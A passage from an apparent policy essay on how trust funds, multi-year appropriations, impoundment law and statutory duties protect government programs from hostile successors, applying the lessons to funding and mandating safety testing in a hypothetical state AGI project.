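The democratic objection to dedicated funds is that their money does not have to compete with other needs each year. If the roads are in decent shape and the hospitals are not, the fuel tax still goes to transport. According to GAO, mandatory spending of all kinds rose from 53% of federal spending in 2007 to 63% in 2017, leaving Congress a smaller share to weigh each year. Congress also does not reserve dedicated funds for the most deserving programs. For instance, the main military pension system has a trust fund, but the Coast Guard's pensions came out of general revenue when GAO compared the two in 2001.

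Defenders of dedicated funds reply that the payers are owed the service, so a legislator who wants to weigh spending the money on hospitals instead is proposing to spend a customer's prepayment. The plants' owners signed contracts to pay for disposal, which the government was to provide from 1998, and the government has been in breach ever since, as the Center on Global Energy Policy (2026) at Columbia University points out. The Department of Energy records $54.2 billion of the Nuclear Waste Fund's liabilities as advances and deferred revenue, the accounting category for payments received for services not yet delivered.

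That reply is convincing for nuclear waste but weaker for the part of Medicare that covers doctors' visits, where GAO found that premiums were set to pay a quarter of the cost and general taxpayers covered the rest. It does not apply to the Prevention and Public Health Fund, whose beneficiaries never paid a dedicated fee.

Annual appropriations gave the public little accountability for nuclear waste. Congress kept yearly control over the program, but the damages have grown to many times the program's budget without anyone voting on them. If Congress had let the program spend without annual appropriations but required audits, a published schedule, and a vote on any large change in cost, legislators might have better understood what they were paying for.

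### Checking a proposed fund

A trust fund can lose revenue when its program succeeds, if the money comes from a fee on an activity that the program reduces. If a state AGI project financed its safety testers through a charge on each system they tested, an order to halt would cut the testers' income just when their work had proved useful. A reserve, or a charge that continues during a halt, would avoid this.

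The designer of a trust fund should check the clause on spending authority, because the rest of the statute can be misleading. The annual appropriation from the Nuclear Waste Fund is "to remain available until expended," but that phrase applies to only $12 million, not to the other $51 billion. More useful wording lets the agency spend the receipts without further appropriation, although it does not oblige a reluctant administration to spend anything.

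Custody also matters because it determines who has the money if the government fails to deliver. Some plant owners postponed a one-time charge for fuel they had burned before April 1983, as their contracts allowed, and by the end of 2025 they owed about $2.8 billion, including interest. The government hasn't delivered the service to them or to the owners who paid, but they still have the money. A designer who doubts that the government will perform could leave the balance with the payers, under a binding duty to pay as the work proceeds, or give it to a separate legal owner.

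Finally, a fund's protection depends on who can divert its balance, and diversion may not require a new statute. In January 2026 the Department of Energy invited states to host "Innovation Campuses" that might make, reprocess and dispose of nuclear fuel. In its 2027 budget request, the department proposed using the Nuclear Waste Fund for campus costs consistent with the 1982 act, including the treatment of spent fuel. *Reprocessing Gamble Could Drain Nuclear Waste Fund, Raise Electricity Prices*, a commentary in POWER, warns that the government could spend the fund on reprocessing, which separates reusable material from spent fuel, and leave too little for a repository.

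Acharya (2026) reports in *Congress welcomes Trump's nuclear waste plan* that the sums are small for now and that the White House would need support from Congress to carry out its wider waste plan. But a broad word such as "treatment" can let officials redirect a fund without changing its name or balance. A fund's founders should define its purpose narrowly and give the payers a right to sue over how the money is used, as well as over late delivery.

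## Multi-year and advance appropriations

Most federal programs have no dedicated fund. How secure their money is during a change of government depends on the terms of the appropriation and on how much the agency has already committed.

Appropriations differ in how long an agency has to sign contracts or award grants with the money. One-year money for fiscal year 2027 expires on September 30, 2027. After that the agency has five years to pay bills under contracts it signed in time, but it can't sign new ones. Multi-year money works the same way but expires after a longer fixed period. No-year money, usually appropriated with the words "available until expended," has no expiry date.

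An advance appropriation protects an agency from late budgets. If Congress gives a laboratory $100 million for fiscal year 2028 in its 2027 appropriations law, the laboratory can open on the first day of that fiscal year even if Congress is deadlocked over the 2028 budget. Advance funds may remain available for one year, several years or indefinitely.

A multi-year procurement contract differs from a multi-year appropriation because the Defense Department can sign a contract for up to five years' worth of ships or aircraft while Congress still appropriates the money a year at a time. Suppose a builder agrees to deliver one ship a year for five years at $500 million each, and spends $300 million at the start on tooling, which it expects to recover at $60 million a ship. If a new Congress stops the program after two ships, the builder still has $180 million of tooling costs to recover, which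 the government must pay up to a ceiling in the contract. Even if the government pays the full $180 million, it saves $1.32 billion by not buying the last three ships, so the charge would not deter a determined opponent.

Some contracts make cancellation much more expensive. In 2010 the new British prime minister, David Cameron, told Parliament that the previous government had signed contracts that made cancelling the second of two aircraft carriers more expensive than building it. Both ships later entered service.

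### Public broadcasting

Congress created the Corporation for Public Broadcasting in 1967 to pass federal money to radio and television stations. In 1972 Richard Nixon, who disliked public television's news coverage, vetoed a bill to fund it for two years. Congress passed a law in 1975 to fund the corporation further in advance, and afterward it usually appropriated the money two years early. A president angry about a broadcast could still ask for a cut, but the cut would normally take effect long after the broadcast.

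Advance appropriations for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting lasted about fifty years. Congress trimmed them in 1995, showing that it could cut advance funding it had already approved. But when Donald Trump proposed ending the corporation's funding in every budget of his first term, Congress kept providing it.

The last two advances to the Corporation for Public Broadcasting were $535 million each, for fiscal years 2026 and 2027. Trump signed the 2027 money into law in March 2025, as part of a bill that funded the whole government. On June 3 he asked Congress to cancel both advances along with about $8 billion of foreign aid. Congress agreed in July, by 51 votes to 48 in the Senate. The corporation announced in August that it would close, and its board voted to dissolve it in January 2026. The Cato Institute's *Republicans Should Cut Waste While Avoiding Pocket Rescissions* counts this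 as a lasting saving that nobody could challenge in court, because Congress made the cut.

Advance funding was supposed to give public broadcasting stations two years' warning of a cut, but they got about ten weeks. The president and Congress cancelled the 2027 funding within five months of approving it, without any change of government.

### Veterans' hospitals and biodefense

Advance funding has worked well for veterans' medical care. Under a law passed in October 2009, Congress began appropriating money for veterans' hospitals and clinics a year early, starting with $48.2 billion for fiscal year 2011. The hospitals stayed open during the government shutdown of October 2013, while other parts of the Department of Veterans Affairs ran short of money. In 2014 Congress extended the arrangement to disability and pension payments.

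Advance funding for veterans has no more legal protection than public broadcasting's had, and a simple majority in Congress could cancel it. But veterans have supporters in both parties, and advance funding solves the problem they had, which was late budgets. It could not protect public broadcasting from the many people in power who wanted to eliminate it.

Project BioShield used a ten-year appropriation to persuade drug companies to invest. They had little reason to develop vaccines and treatments for anthrax or smallpox attacks, because the government was the only likely buyer and might lose interest. Congress therefore appropriated about $5.6 billion for purchases from 2004 to 2013. The government would mostly pay on delivery, so companies needed to believe that the money would still be there years later.

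The BioShield fund survived the change from George W. Bush to Barack Obama, but Congress moved well over $1 billion of it to other health work, including pandemic flu preparations and earlier-stage drug research. When the ten years ended, BioShield went back to annual appropriations. The funding also did not ensure that suppliers delivered. In 2006 the government cancelled the first big contract, $877.5 million for an anthrax vaccine from VaxGen, after the company missed a deadline.

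### The Impoundment Control Act

Nixon also refused to spend money that Congress had appropriated for programs he disliked. Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which is based on the premise that the president must commit appropriated money unless a law allows otherwise. According to GAO's *Impoundment Control Act*, the president can lawfully withhold money in two ways and must send Congress a special message in either case.

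A deferral delays spending, at most until the end of the fiscal year. It is lawful only to provide for contingencies, to capture savings from changed requirements or greater efficiency, or where another law specifically allows it, so an administration may not defer spending simply because it dislikes the program.

A rescission proposal asks Congress to cancel appropriated money, and the president may make one because of a policy disagreement. The president may withhold the money for 45 days of continuous congressional session while Congress considers the request. If Congress has not passed a rescission bill by then, the agency must make the money available again.

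The Cato Institute's *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026) explains that rescission bills move on an expedited schedule and senators cannot filibuster them. An ordinary appropriations bill usually needs 60 of 100 senators to end debate, so the minority party can bargain for things it wants. Months later, a bare majority can cancel the funding the minority won and keep its own. Public broadcasting lost its money this way, and any program that depends on a cross-party deal could lose its money the same way.

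GAO, which works for Congress, reviews each special message and reports money that the president has withheld without sending one. If an agency will not release money, the head of GAO may sue. GAO sued in 1975 and dropped the case after the government released the money.

In 2025 GAO found violations of the Impoundment Control Act involving the National Institutes of Health, the Head Start preschool program, the Institute of Museum and Library Services and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. It found no violation when the Department of Homeland Security laid off staff at three internal watchdog offices, including its civil rights office. An administration may therefore be able to dismiss a project's safety testers without violating the act.

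### Waiting for the money to expire

The 45-day rule has a gap at the end of the fiscal year. If the president proposes a rescission in June and Congress does nothing, the agency gets the money back in time to use it. But if the president sends the request in September and holds the money for 45 days, the money expires first, so congressional inaction cancels the spending instead of preserving it. Budget specialists call this a pocket rescission.

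On August 28, 2025, Trump sent Congress 15 proposals to cancel nearly $5 billion of foreign aid. The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) noted that all of the money would expire within 45 days. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2025) calculated that Congress would have until October 23 to consider the request, about three weeks after the money expired. No president had used this tactic, called a pocket rescission, since 1977, according to CBS News' *Trump cancels nearly $1 billion in spending approved by Congress*.

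Aid groups were already in court over money the administration had frozen earlier. Two weeks before the August message, an appeals court had ruled that they could not sue under the Constitution. Judge Florence Pan dissented, calling the ruling "as startling as it is erroneous" (OPB, *President Trump can continue to withhold billions in foreign aid, court rules*, 2025). According to Public Citizen, which represented some of the groups, the court did not rule out a claim under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging agency decisions.

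The groups won on that claim in early September. District Judge Amir Ali found that the government had not justified departing from "the bedrock expectation that Congress's appropriations must be followed," as Bloomberg Government's *Trump Loses Latest Legal Round Over Billions in Foreign Aid* reported. The government went to the Supreme Court, and the Chief Justice partly paused his order on September 9, according to the docket for *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition* (2025).

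On September 26 the full Court let the administration keep about $4 billion frozen, with three justices dissenting, and the money expired four days later. The majority thought the 1974 act probably barred the groups from suing, and gave weight to the president's role in foreign affairs. It did not decide whether pocket rescissions are legal.

Trump did this again on September 25, 2026. With five days left in the fiscal year and the House out of session until November, he announced that he was cancelling about $810 million in 11 accounts. CBS News reports that $567 million of this was for services to refugees and other migrants, so the tactic had moved from foreign aid to domestic programs. Senator Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, accused the White House budget office of withholding the money for months in preparation.

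GAO told Congress on September 29 that the withholding was illegal, according to Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending*. The money expired the next day. Seven states have sued to undo the cancellation. As of October 7, no court had upheld a pocket rescission on the merits, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration Again Illegally Impounds Federal Funds*.

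Defenders of pocket rescissions argue that Congress chose the expiry date and, as Legislative Procedure's *Pocket Rescissions Are Not Illegal* points out, could easily have set a later one. The administration adds that the Impoundment Control Act allows a 45-day hold and makes no exception for September. GAO acknowledges that its position has changed over the years, but replies that the act does not let a president shorten the period in which an agency may use an appropriation.

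GAO has the better argument. Unspent money lapses on its expiry date, but that does not justify a president's refusal to spend it before then. On the defenders' reading, a president could cancel any annual program by sending a message in September, and the rule that the money must be released if Congress does not act would have almost no effect.

For now, though, being right has not helped the recipients. The Supreme Court has indicated that they probably can't sue under the Administrative Procedure Act to enforce the spending laws. GAO can sue, but a case filed in the last week of September is unlikely to finish before the money expires. One bill in Congress could close this gap by requiring the budget office to release money at least 90 days before it expires. But according to The UnPopulist's *Trump Unilaterally Cancels Congressionally Approved Spending on Immigration Services*, Republican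 leaders rejected a proposal to ban rescission requests in the last quarter of the year.

This tactic does not work on no-year money, because it never expires. Multi-year money is exposed mainly in its final year, and one-year money is exposed every September.

### Paying the money out early

An obvious way to protect money from a change of government is to spend it before the other party takes office. The Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund is the largest recent test of this approach. Congress created it in August 2022 with $27 billion for clean energy and gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) until September 30, 2024, to commit the money. In August 2024 the EPA awarded $20 billion to eight nonprofits to lend to projects such as solar installations and efficient buildings.

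The EPA moved the money into Citibank accounts for the nonprofits to draw on, rather than leaving it in the Treasury to pay out as bills came in. On paper, the money was about as safe as federal money gets, because Congress had appropriated it, the EPA had signed the grant agreements, and the cash had left the Treasury.

The new administration froze the accounts in February 2025, within a month of taking office, and terminated the grants on March 11. It could act quickly because Citibank was acting as a financial agent of the United States, as Columbia Law School's *A Big Win in Few Words* notes. The nonprofits needed the bank's cooperation to get their money, and the bank took instructions from the government.

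Lee Zeldin, the EPA's administrator, accused the nonprofits of mismanagement and potential fraud. The Spokesman-Review's *Trump’s EPA was wrong to terminate billions in climate grants* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The days of throwing gold bars off the Titanic are over." Judge Tanya Chutkan said the government provided no evidence of fraud when the court asked for it, the Los Angeles Times' *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration was wrong* (2026) reports. The awards also came before the election and under a deadline that Congress had set. Still, such a large transfer to a handful of new organizations gave opponents something to attack.

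Chutkan issued an injunction for the nonprofits in April 2025. A three-judge appeals panel overturned it two to one in September, and the full court then agreed to rehear the case. JURIST's *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration wrongly terminated climate funds* (2026) reports that the five grantees who sued account for roughly $16 billion of the $20 billion.

In July 2025, while the case was pending, Congress repealed the section that created the fund and cancelled the money that the EPA had not yet obligated. The nonprofits argued that Congress had deliberately left the obligated money alone. The EPA replied that it could not violate a repealed statute.

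In a one-page judgment on August 4, 2026, the full D.C. Circuit voted six to four to bar the EPA from carrying out the terminations (*Climate United Fund v. Citibank, N.A.*). The six judges found that the EPA had probably broken the 2022 law by trying to take the money back "based solely on a policy disagreement." The other parts of the injunction, including the order to pay out the money, survived only because the judges split five to five, which leaves a lower court's decision in place.

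Five judges thought that the repeal probably did not affect money the EPA had already committed and paid out. Four thought that the EPA could now probably end the grants without violating the 2022 law. One of these four, Chief Judge Srinivasan, would have ruled against the terminations if Congress had not passed the repeal. Seven of the ten judges would have protected the grants from the executive acting alone, but fewer thought the grants were probably still safe after Congress repealed the underlying law.

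Judge Millett agreed that the terminations were probably unlawful. But Congress had also cancelled the EPA's budget for running the program, and she doubted that a court could make the agency use other money to administer the grants. A founder who secures the grants but leaves the administrative costs to later budgets could lose the program that way.

The nonprofits still can't freely use the money. *EPA climate grant deal avoids Supreme Court emergency docket* (Guillén and Chemnick, 2026) describes an agreement that keeps it frozen while the government appeals. On November 2, the EPA and Citibank both asked the Supreme Court to take the case. The Court had not responded by December 3, according to *EPA climate grants* (Johansson, 2026).

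One grantee, the Coalition for Green Capital, had withdrawn some money before the appeals court paused the payments. The Climate Litigation Database's *Climate United Fund v. Citibank, N.A.* records an order of October 9 confirming that the pause did not apply to that money. Withdrawing money from Citibank therefore helped protect it, whereas moving the grants from the Treasury to Citibank had done little.

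The Supreme Court may also have to decide which court should hear such cases. The government says the grants are contracts, so the nonprofits should sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award compensation but can't order an agency to keep a program going. If the government wins, obligating grants will protect programs much less, because a new administration could end the grants, stop the work and leave the recipients to seek damages. Phillis (2026) reports in *Trump wants the Supreme Court to let his EPA cancel billions* that the EPA expects a victory to help it against other grant lawsuits.

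Those other cases have gone against the administration at the first stage. In July 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the administration from using a change in its priorities as grounds for ending billions of dollars in grants (Gillies, 2026, *Federal Judge Rules Trump Administration Can Not Terminate Billions in Federal Grants*). A judge in South Carolina ruled that the EPA had unlawfully cancelled nearly $3 billion of environmental justice grants, but the plaintiffs had to return to court in September to ask the judge to preserve the money during the appeal (Briseño, 2026, *Cities, Groups Ask Judge To Keep $3B EPA Grant Funding Alive*).

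### A $10 billion program meets a hostile successor

Suppose a program will cost $10 billion over five years, at $2 billion a year. A president who opposes it takes office at the end of the second year, when the agency has obligated $4 billion. The status of the remaining $6 billion depends on how Congress funded the program.

| Funding | Obligated | Appropriated but not obligated | Not yet appropriated | How opponents stop the remaining $6 billion |
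|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | $4 billion | None | $6 billion | Either chamber refuses to fund it |
| Advance, one year ahead | $4 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion | A rescission or impoundment for the next $2 billion, then refusal to fund the rest |
| Multi-year, all at the start | $4 billion | $6 billion | None | A rescission by simple majorities in both chambers, or impoundment |

Deadlock in Congress is enough to end a program funded annually, because its money must be approved each year. With multi-year funding, opponents in Congress must instead pass a rescission to cancel money already approved. They can't do that if they control only one chamber, though they could still block an annual appropriation. If they control both chambers and the presidency, as Republicans did in 2025, they can end either kind of program.

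A president's options for withholding money also depend on how long it remains available. If multi-year money expires after year five, an administration could spend as little as possible for three years and then, while still in office, propose a rescission in the money's final weeks. Money available for ten years would outlast two presidential terms, and no-year money would never expire, although an administration could still spend it very slowly.

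The $4 billion of obligations is safer, but part of it can still be cut. Suppose the agency has paid out $2.5 billion and owes $1.5 billion for future work. If the president ends the contracts and pays $500 million for unfinished work and closing costs, the government avoids spending the other $1 billion. Together with the $6 billion, that saves $7 billion of the original $10 billion, whichever type of funding Congress chose.

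Multi-year funding protects a program more if its founders use it to sign longer contracts. An agency generally can't commit money that Congress has not yet appropriated, so under annual funding it could have obligated at most $4 billion by the time the successor took office. With all $10 billion available, it might have obligated $8 billion. If it has still paid out only $2.5 billion, and the larger contracts cost $1.5 billion to close, the successor saves $4 billion by canceling them and keeps the $2 billion that was never obligated. Ending the program then saves $6 billion instead of $7 billion, and the cost of closing it triples.

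Obligated money is better protected than money that has only been appropriated, because contractors have a legal claim to be paid. For this reason, rescissions usually apply to unobligated money, as the 2025 climate repeal did. A pocket rescission also works only on unobligated money. But in this example, doubling the obligations protected only $1 billion more, all of it for shutdown costs, from which taxpayers would have received nothing useful.

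### Yearly control and steadier planning

An agency that knows its budget for five years can hire permanent staff, order equipment in bulk and start work that takes more than a year to finish. Agencies funded annually often begin the year without a budget. The longer commitment was essential for a program like BioShield because companies would not have invested based on one year's appropriation.

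Advance appropriations require legislators to decide with worse information. Congress has to fund veterans' hospitals more than a year before anyone knows how many patients will come. In July 2024 the veterans' department said it would need about $12 billion more for medical care in the coming year than it had requested, and by the autumn it had cut that to $6.6 billion. The advance appropriation sets a minimum, and Congress can add money later. A program with a single five-year appropriation has no such routine correction, so if its costs double or its purpose becomes obsolete, somebody has to take the initiative to reopen it.

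Congress loses less control than it seems to, because it can still rescind the money by a simple majority. The executive may gain more than the program does. A large unspent balance gives each new administration years to delay, redirect or withhold money, and events in 2025 and 2026 suggest that courts may not stop it in time. The Cato Institute thinks most of the cancelled spending was wasteful, but it still warns Republicans that a Democratic president could use pocket rescissions against defense and immigration enforcement.

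Multi-year funding is easier to defend for work whose cost is predictable and whose need will not change much. Building a frontier AI system meets neither condition, while testing one comes closer. In a government AGI project, Congress could give the safety testers five years of funding and the builders only one, so that a budget deadlock would stop the builders first.

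## Duties written into statute

A statute can require officials to run safety tests and publish the results. Five years of funding would pay for that work without requiring anyone to do it. How effective the statutory duty is depends on how Congress words it and who can sue to enforce it.

### The parts of a duty

Courts usually read "shall" as a command and "may" as permission, so an official who "may" publish a report can lawfully choose never to publish one. Adding a phrase such as "as appropriate" makes a command nearly as weak as a permission, because the official decides what is appropriate.

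A duty also needs a deadline and one named official responsible for it. If a committee is responsible, its members can wait for one another to act, and it is harder to know whom to blame. Without a deadline, a court has to decide whether a delay has become unreasonable, and judges may accept long delays.

A statutory duty should require an output that an outsider can check. A judge can easily tell whether an agency has decided an application, but not whether it has "promoted safety." In 2004 the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges may compel an agency only to take a specific action that the law requires, not to comply generally with a broad goal.

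The statute should also specify what happens if the official does nothing. The safer default is for work to stop, as with a safety board that has no members, so the law should forbid anyone to use a system until its safety report is published.

The table compares three real duties.

| Part | Yucca Mountain license | US National Climate Assessment | UK carbon budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | A research program spread across many agencies | The minister responsible for climate policy |
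| Deadline | Three years after the application, or four with a written explanation | At least every four years | A fixed date for each budget |
| Output | A decision to approve or disapprove | A report on listed subjects | A cap on emissions over five years |
| If nobody acts | No repository | No new report | No new cap, though earlier ones stand |
| Who has sued and won | States that store nuclear waste | Environmental groups | Campaign groups |

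### Standing and mandamus

US federal courts will hear a case only from someone with standing. The person suing must show that the official's conduct injured them personally and that a court order would probably remedy the injury. If the law requires an inspector to publish a yearly report on a dam and the inspector stops, a town below the dam that uses the report to plan evacuations could probably sue. Someone a thousand miles away could not sue just because they think officials should obey the law.

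Congress can write a right to sue into a statute, but the Supreme Court still requires plaintiffs to show a real injury. In 1998 it found such an injury when voters could not get information that a statute entitled them to. In 2021 it added that the lack of information must have had some harmful effect. A duty to publish is therefore easiest to enforce when particular people use what the agency publishes.

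If an official fails to act, a court can issue a writ of mandamus, an order to perform a duty. Judges reserve it for clear duties and can refuse it even when an agency has broken the law. The writ also usually leaves the decision itself to the agency. For example, a judge can order a regulator to rule on a license application, but not to grant the license.

### The Yucca Mountain order

The law that created the Nuclear Waste Fund also gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission three years to rule on an application for a repository. The Department of Energy applied to build one at Yucca Mountain in June 2008. In October 2010, without his colleagues' agreement, the commission's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, ordered the staff to end their review. According to a judge in a later court case, he also told them to remove key findings from their reports on the site. The commission formally suspended the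 licensing process in September 2011. GAO found that by then officials had dismantled most of what the process needed and given up its specially equipped hearing facility.

South Carolina and Washington, which were storing waste that had nowhere else to go, asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., for a writ of mandamus. The court gave Congress a year to change the law, but Congress did not act. In August 2013 the court granted the writ by two votes to one. In *In re Aiken County*, Brett Kavanaugh (2013), later a Supreme Court justice, wrote that unless the executive has a constitutional objection, it must carry out a statutory duty while appropriated money remains, and may not refuse because it disagrees with the policy.

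The commission had $11.1 million left. It argued that this was too little to finish the review and that Congress, by providing no more, had shown it wanted the work to end. Kavanaugh replied that Congress often funds long projects in steps, and that an agency may not treat a small appropriation as a repeal.

Merrick Garland, the chief judge, dissented because courts do not issue the writ "to do a useless thing." He expected the commission to spend the money unpacking its boxes and packing them up again. The commission had asked for $99.1 million in the last year it expected licensing to proceed, and 288 objections to the application were still unresolved. Garland also pointed out that the court had previously refused the writ when an agency was eight years past an express deadline.

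The order achieved more than Garland predicted. The staff finished a five-volume safety report in January 2015, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Licensing Yucca Mountain*. They found that the application met the requirements except for some land and water rights that the Department of Energy had not obtained. They also completed an environmental study and made the case documents public. But the decision is now about fifteen years late. The hearing that must come before it is still suspended, according to the Commission's *High-Level Waste Disposal*, and Congress has provided no more money for the review.

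A statutory duty depends on annual funding as much as a program does, but a cheap duty, such as publishing existing results, is harder to stop by withholding money.

In a part of the opinion that no other judge joined, Kavanaugh wrote that presidents could decline to prosecute private offenders for almost any reason, including a policy disagreement, but could not ignore a duty governing the executive's own conduct because they disagreed with the policy. On this view, Congress would do better to require a state AGI project to test its own systems than to rely on a regulator to prosecute a contractor for failing to test its systems.

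### The National Climate Assessment

Since 1990, a US statute has required a report to Congress and the president on climate change at least every four years. The report must analyze the effects on areas such as agriculture, energy and human health, according to a notice from the U.S. Global Change Research Program (2024), which produces the report. The program coordinates research across 15 agencies and departments, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* explains.

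Governments have often missed the deadline. The first edition appeared in 2000 and the fifth in November 2023. A strict four-year cycle would have produced eight by then. Environmental groups sued the George W. Bush administration over an overdue assessment and won in 2007, and the administration issued one the following year.

On April 28, 2025, the Trump administration dismissed by email the more than 400 experts writing the sixth National Climate Assessment. AFP's *US climate assessment thrown into doubt as Trump dismisses authors* (2025) quotes the email as saying that the report's scope was being "reevaluated," with no date for resuming work. The administration also took down the website that held the earlier editions.

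The dismissals did not clearly break the law. The next edition isn't due until November 2027, so nobody can sue over a missed deadline yet. The 1990 act also lists the subjects the assessment must cover but doesn't require independent scientists to write it.

The administration has since tried to control the assessment rather than abandon it. It disbanded the research program, later reinstated it, and in July 2026 appointed Matthew Wielicki, a geochemist who has often criticized mainstream climate science, to lead it. Green reports in *New Leader of Major US Climate Program Doesn’t Believe the Science* that a White House spokesperson said the administration would ensure that the program "fulfills its legal mandate." An undated draft, *CWG Proposal to Reform NCA Process*, proposes replacing the sixth edition with a "National Global Change Assessment" on roughly the same schedule, in late 2027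 or early 2028. It is unclear whether the administration has adopted that plan.

On August 25, 2026, the program and the White House science office also proposed amending the fifth edition to call its worst-case projections implausible and advise agencies not to use them (Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila, *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study*, 2026). Scientists had already accepted that recent trends made the worst-case scenario implausible and planned to drop it from the next international report, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Trump administration wants to revise the latest National Climate Assessment* (2026). But Carlos Martinez, a climate scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, said that revising a finished assessment was unprecedented and that nobody had consulted its authors. Other experts question whether the proposal follows the government's rules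 for influential scientific assessments (Climate.us, *Climate experts respond to the government's plan*, 2026). As of September, the administration had not said when it would decide.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had published the Arctic Report Card every year since 2006 but cancelled the 2026 edition without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *‘Trying to bury the science’*. The report card apparently had no mandate comparable to the national assessment's, so this one comparison suggests that the 1990 duty has had some effect. The government will probably publish something called a national assessment, but the duty does little to ensure that it will be good. Some of the dismissed scientists have begun publishing their own reviews in journals, but these do not replace the federal report (UA.News' *Dismissed scientists in the US publish climate change report*).

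### The UK Climate Change Act

The Climate Change Act of 2008 requires each British government to make a public decision by a fixed date. It sets a target for 2050, which Parliament raised in 2019 from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero. Ministers must also legislate carbon budgets, which cap the country's total emissions over five-year periods and are set about twelve years before they begin. The deadline for the seventh budget, which covers 2038 to 2042, was June 30, 2026, according to Business News Wales' *Fairness Must Drive Seventh Carbon Budget Plans, MPs Tell Government*.

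An independent Climate Change Committee recommends the level of each carbon budget, and ministers who choose a different level must publish their reasons. In June 2026 the Labour government followed the committee's advice and proposed an 87% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2040 (Beament, *Government commits to 87% cut in UK’s climate emissions by 2040*). MPs approved the target comfortably despite opposition from the Conservatives and Reform UK (Holder, *'A decisive moment'*).

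The Climate Change Committee can't make ministers follow its advice. In November 2026 Parliament's Energy Security and Net Zero Committee, a group of MPs that monitors energy and climate policy, complained that the government had failed to act on the Climate Change Committee's recommendations. Earlier that year, another group of MPs warned that contradictory decisions, such as airport expansion, made net zero look like a "conditional ambition."

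Courts have enforced the duty to plan for the carbon budgets. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the Conservative government's net zero strategy was unlawful. Officials had not told the minister how much each policy would contribute, and the policies they had quantified fell about 5% short of the cuts needed for the sixth carbon budget. The government wrote a new plan, which the court also ruled unlawful in May 2024, because the minister had too little information about the risk that policies would fail. The rulings made ministers plan more carefully but left the choice of policies to them. A Labour government published the replacement plan in October 2025.

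British emissions have fallen by almost 42% since the Climate Change Act passed, according to Heylings in *The Conservatives have traded conservation for a scorched earth policy*. The decline of coal power contributed to that fall, but it had other causes besides the act. The act survived the changes of government in 2010 and 2024, when both main parties supported it.

That agreement has ended. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act if her party wins a majority. *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (Ward, 2025) criticises the plan. In a speech reprinted in Bradley's *The Wages of Climate Hysteria*, Claire Coutinho, a former Conservative energy secretary, argues that expensive energy is driving industry to countries that burn more coal.

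Conservative MP Andrew Bowie was due to propose repeal on September 2, 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026). Heylings, a Liberal Democrat opponent, writes that the plan would also have abolished the committee and that the Conservatives dropped it the night before, perhaps because Bowie had just become their energy spokesman.

A future government with a Commons majority could repeal or amend the UK's Climate Change Act 2008, and the House of Lords could delay it by only about a year. Until the law changes, a government that dislikes carbon budgets has to set them anyway or openly miss a deadline.

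### Two drafts of the same duty

Suppose Congress wants a state AGI project to publish its test results before anyone uses a new system. A weak draft might read:

> The Secretary should make information about safety testing available to the public, as appropriate, in a timely manner.

A hostile official could evade this provision without breaking it. The word "should" does not make it binding, and the Secretary may decide that publication is never appropriate. A one-page summary issued a year later would arguably comply, and the project could use the system in the meantime. The provision creates no clear duty for a court to enforce.

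A strong draft is longer:

> The Director of Testing shall publish the full results of every test on the official list, including failed and unfinished tests, at least 30 days before first use of a covered system. A covered system is one trained with more than a stated amount of computing power, or any modified version of it. If the Director's post is vacant, the most senior career tester shall perform this duty. Until those 30 days have passed, nobody inside or outside the project may use the system except to test it, and no appropriated money is available for any other use. The Director may withhold details that would endanger national security, but shall publish whether the system passed each test and give the full results to the intelligence committees of both chambers. Any state or person whom missing results prevent from preparing for the system's risks may sue, and the court shall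 rule within 30 days.

The easiest way to evade this draft's requirements is to change the official list of tests. If the Secretary can do that, the project can replace a hard test with an easy one and still publish excellent results on time. The climate assessment has a similar weakness, because officials can meet the duty to publish while changing what they publish. Congress could make tests harder to remove by requiring an independent technical body to approve each removal and publish its reasons.

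An official could exploit the definitions by calling months of ordinary work "testing" or by training a system just below the computing threshold. The Secretary could dismiss the Director and appoint an ally. Jaczko's conduct suggests how much a determined insider can do before a court intervenes. The Director could withhold nearly everything on security grounds, but the public would still see which tests the system failed.

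The project might use the system in secret. Nobody can sue over a breach they don't know about, so the law would also need to protect staff who report breaches and give outside inspectors access to records of when the system runs.

A president might claim that the ban is unconstitutional for military uses. Kavanaugh's opinion for the court accepted that a president may decline to follow a statute on constitutional grounds until a court finally rules otherwise. In the part he wrote only for himself, he left open whether a president may do the same with a limit on how officials spend appropriated money, so the spending ban in the second clause might not help.

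The 30-day limit on the court matters because the Yucca Mountain litigation took about three years to produce an order. During a slow case, the system would stay switched off if the project obeys the second clause and keep running if the project ignores it.

An administration with allies in Congress could get the duty suspended for a year by having one sentence added to a large spending bill. Opponents of the whole project could also use the draft to stop every new system by cutting the testers' budget.

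### Old rules and busy courts

Detailed duties become outdated, but they stay in force until Congress changes the law. In 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to work only on Yucca Mountain, and almost forty years later the law still authorizes no other site. Congress has even fixed the design of a rocket by law. If it had required every climate assessment to emphasize the worst-case scenario, scientists would still have to do so even though they no longer find that scenario plausible.

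A law that named particular AI tests would probably become outdated sooner. Developers might train systems to pass them, or a new system might be dangerous in a way the tests don't measure. Legislators could let a technical body of experts update the list, but anyone who can update it can also weaken it. A sensible compromise is to set in statute the parts that depend little on technology, such as the waiting period and the duty to report failures, and let the technical body revise the tests.

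Mandates also move decisions to judges, who consider only the duty at issue in the case. An agency with ten overdue tasks may have to put its staff on the one that somebody sued over, even if another matters more. In 1991, the appeals court in Washington refused to order the Food and Drug Administration to make faster decisions on generic drugs because the order would have interfered with the agency's priorities.

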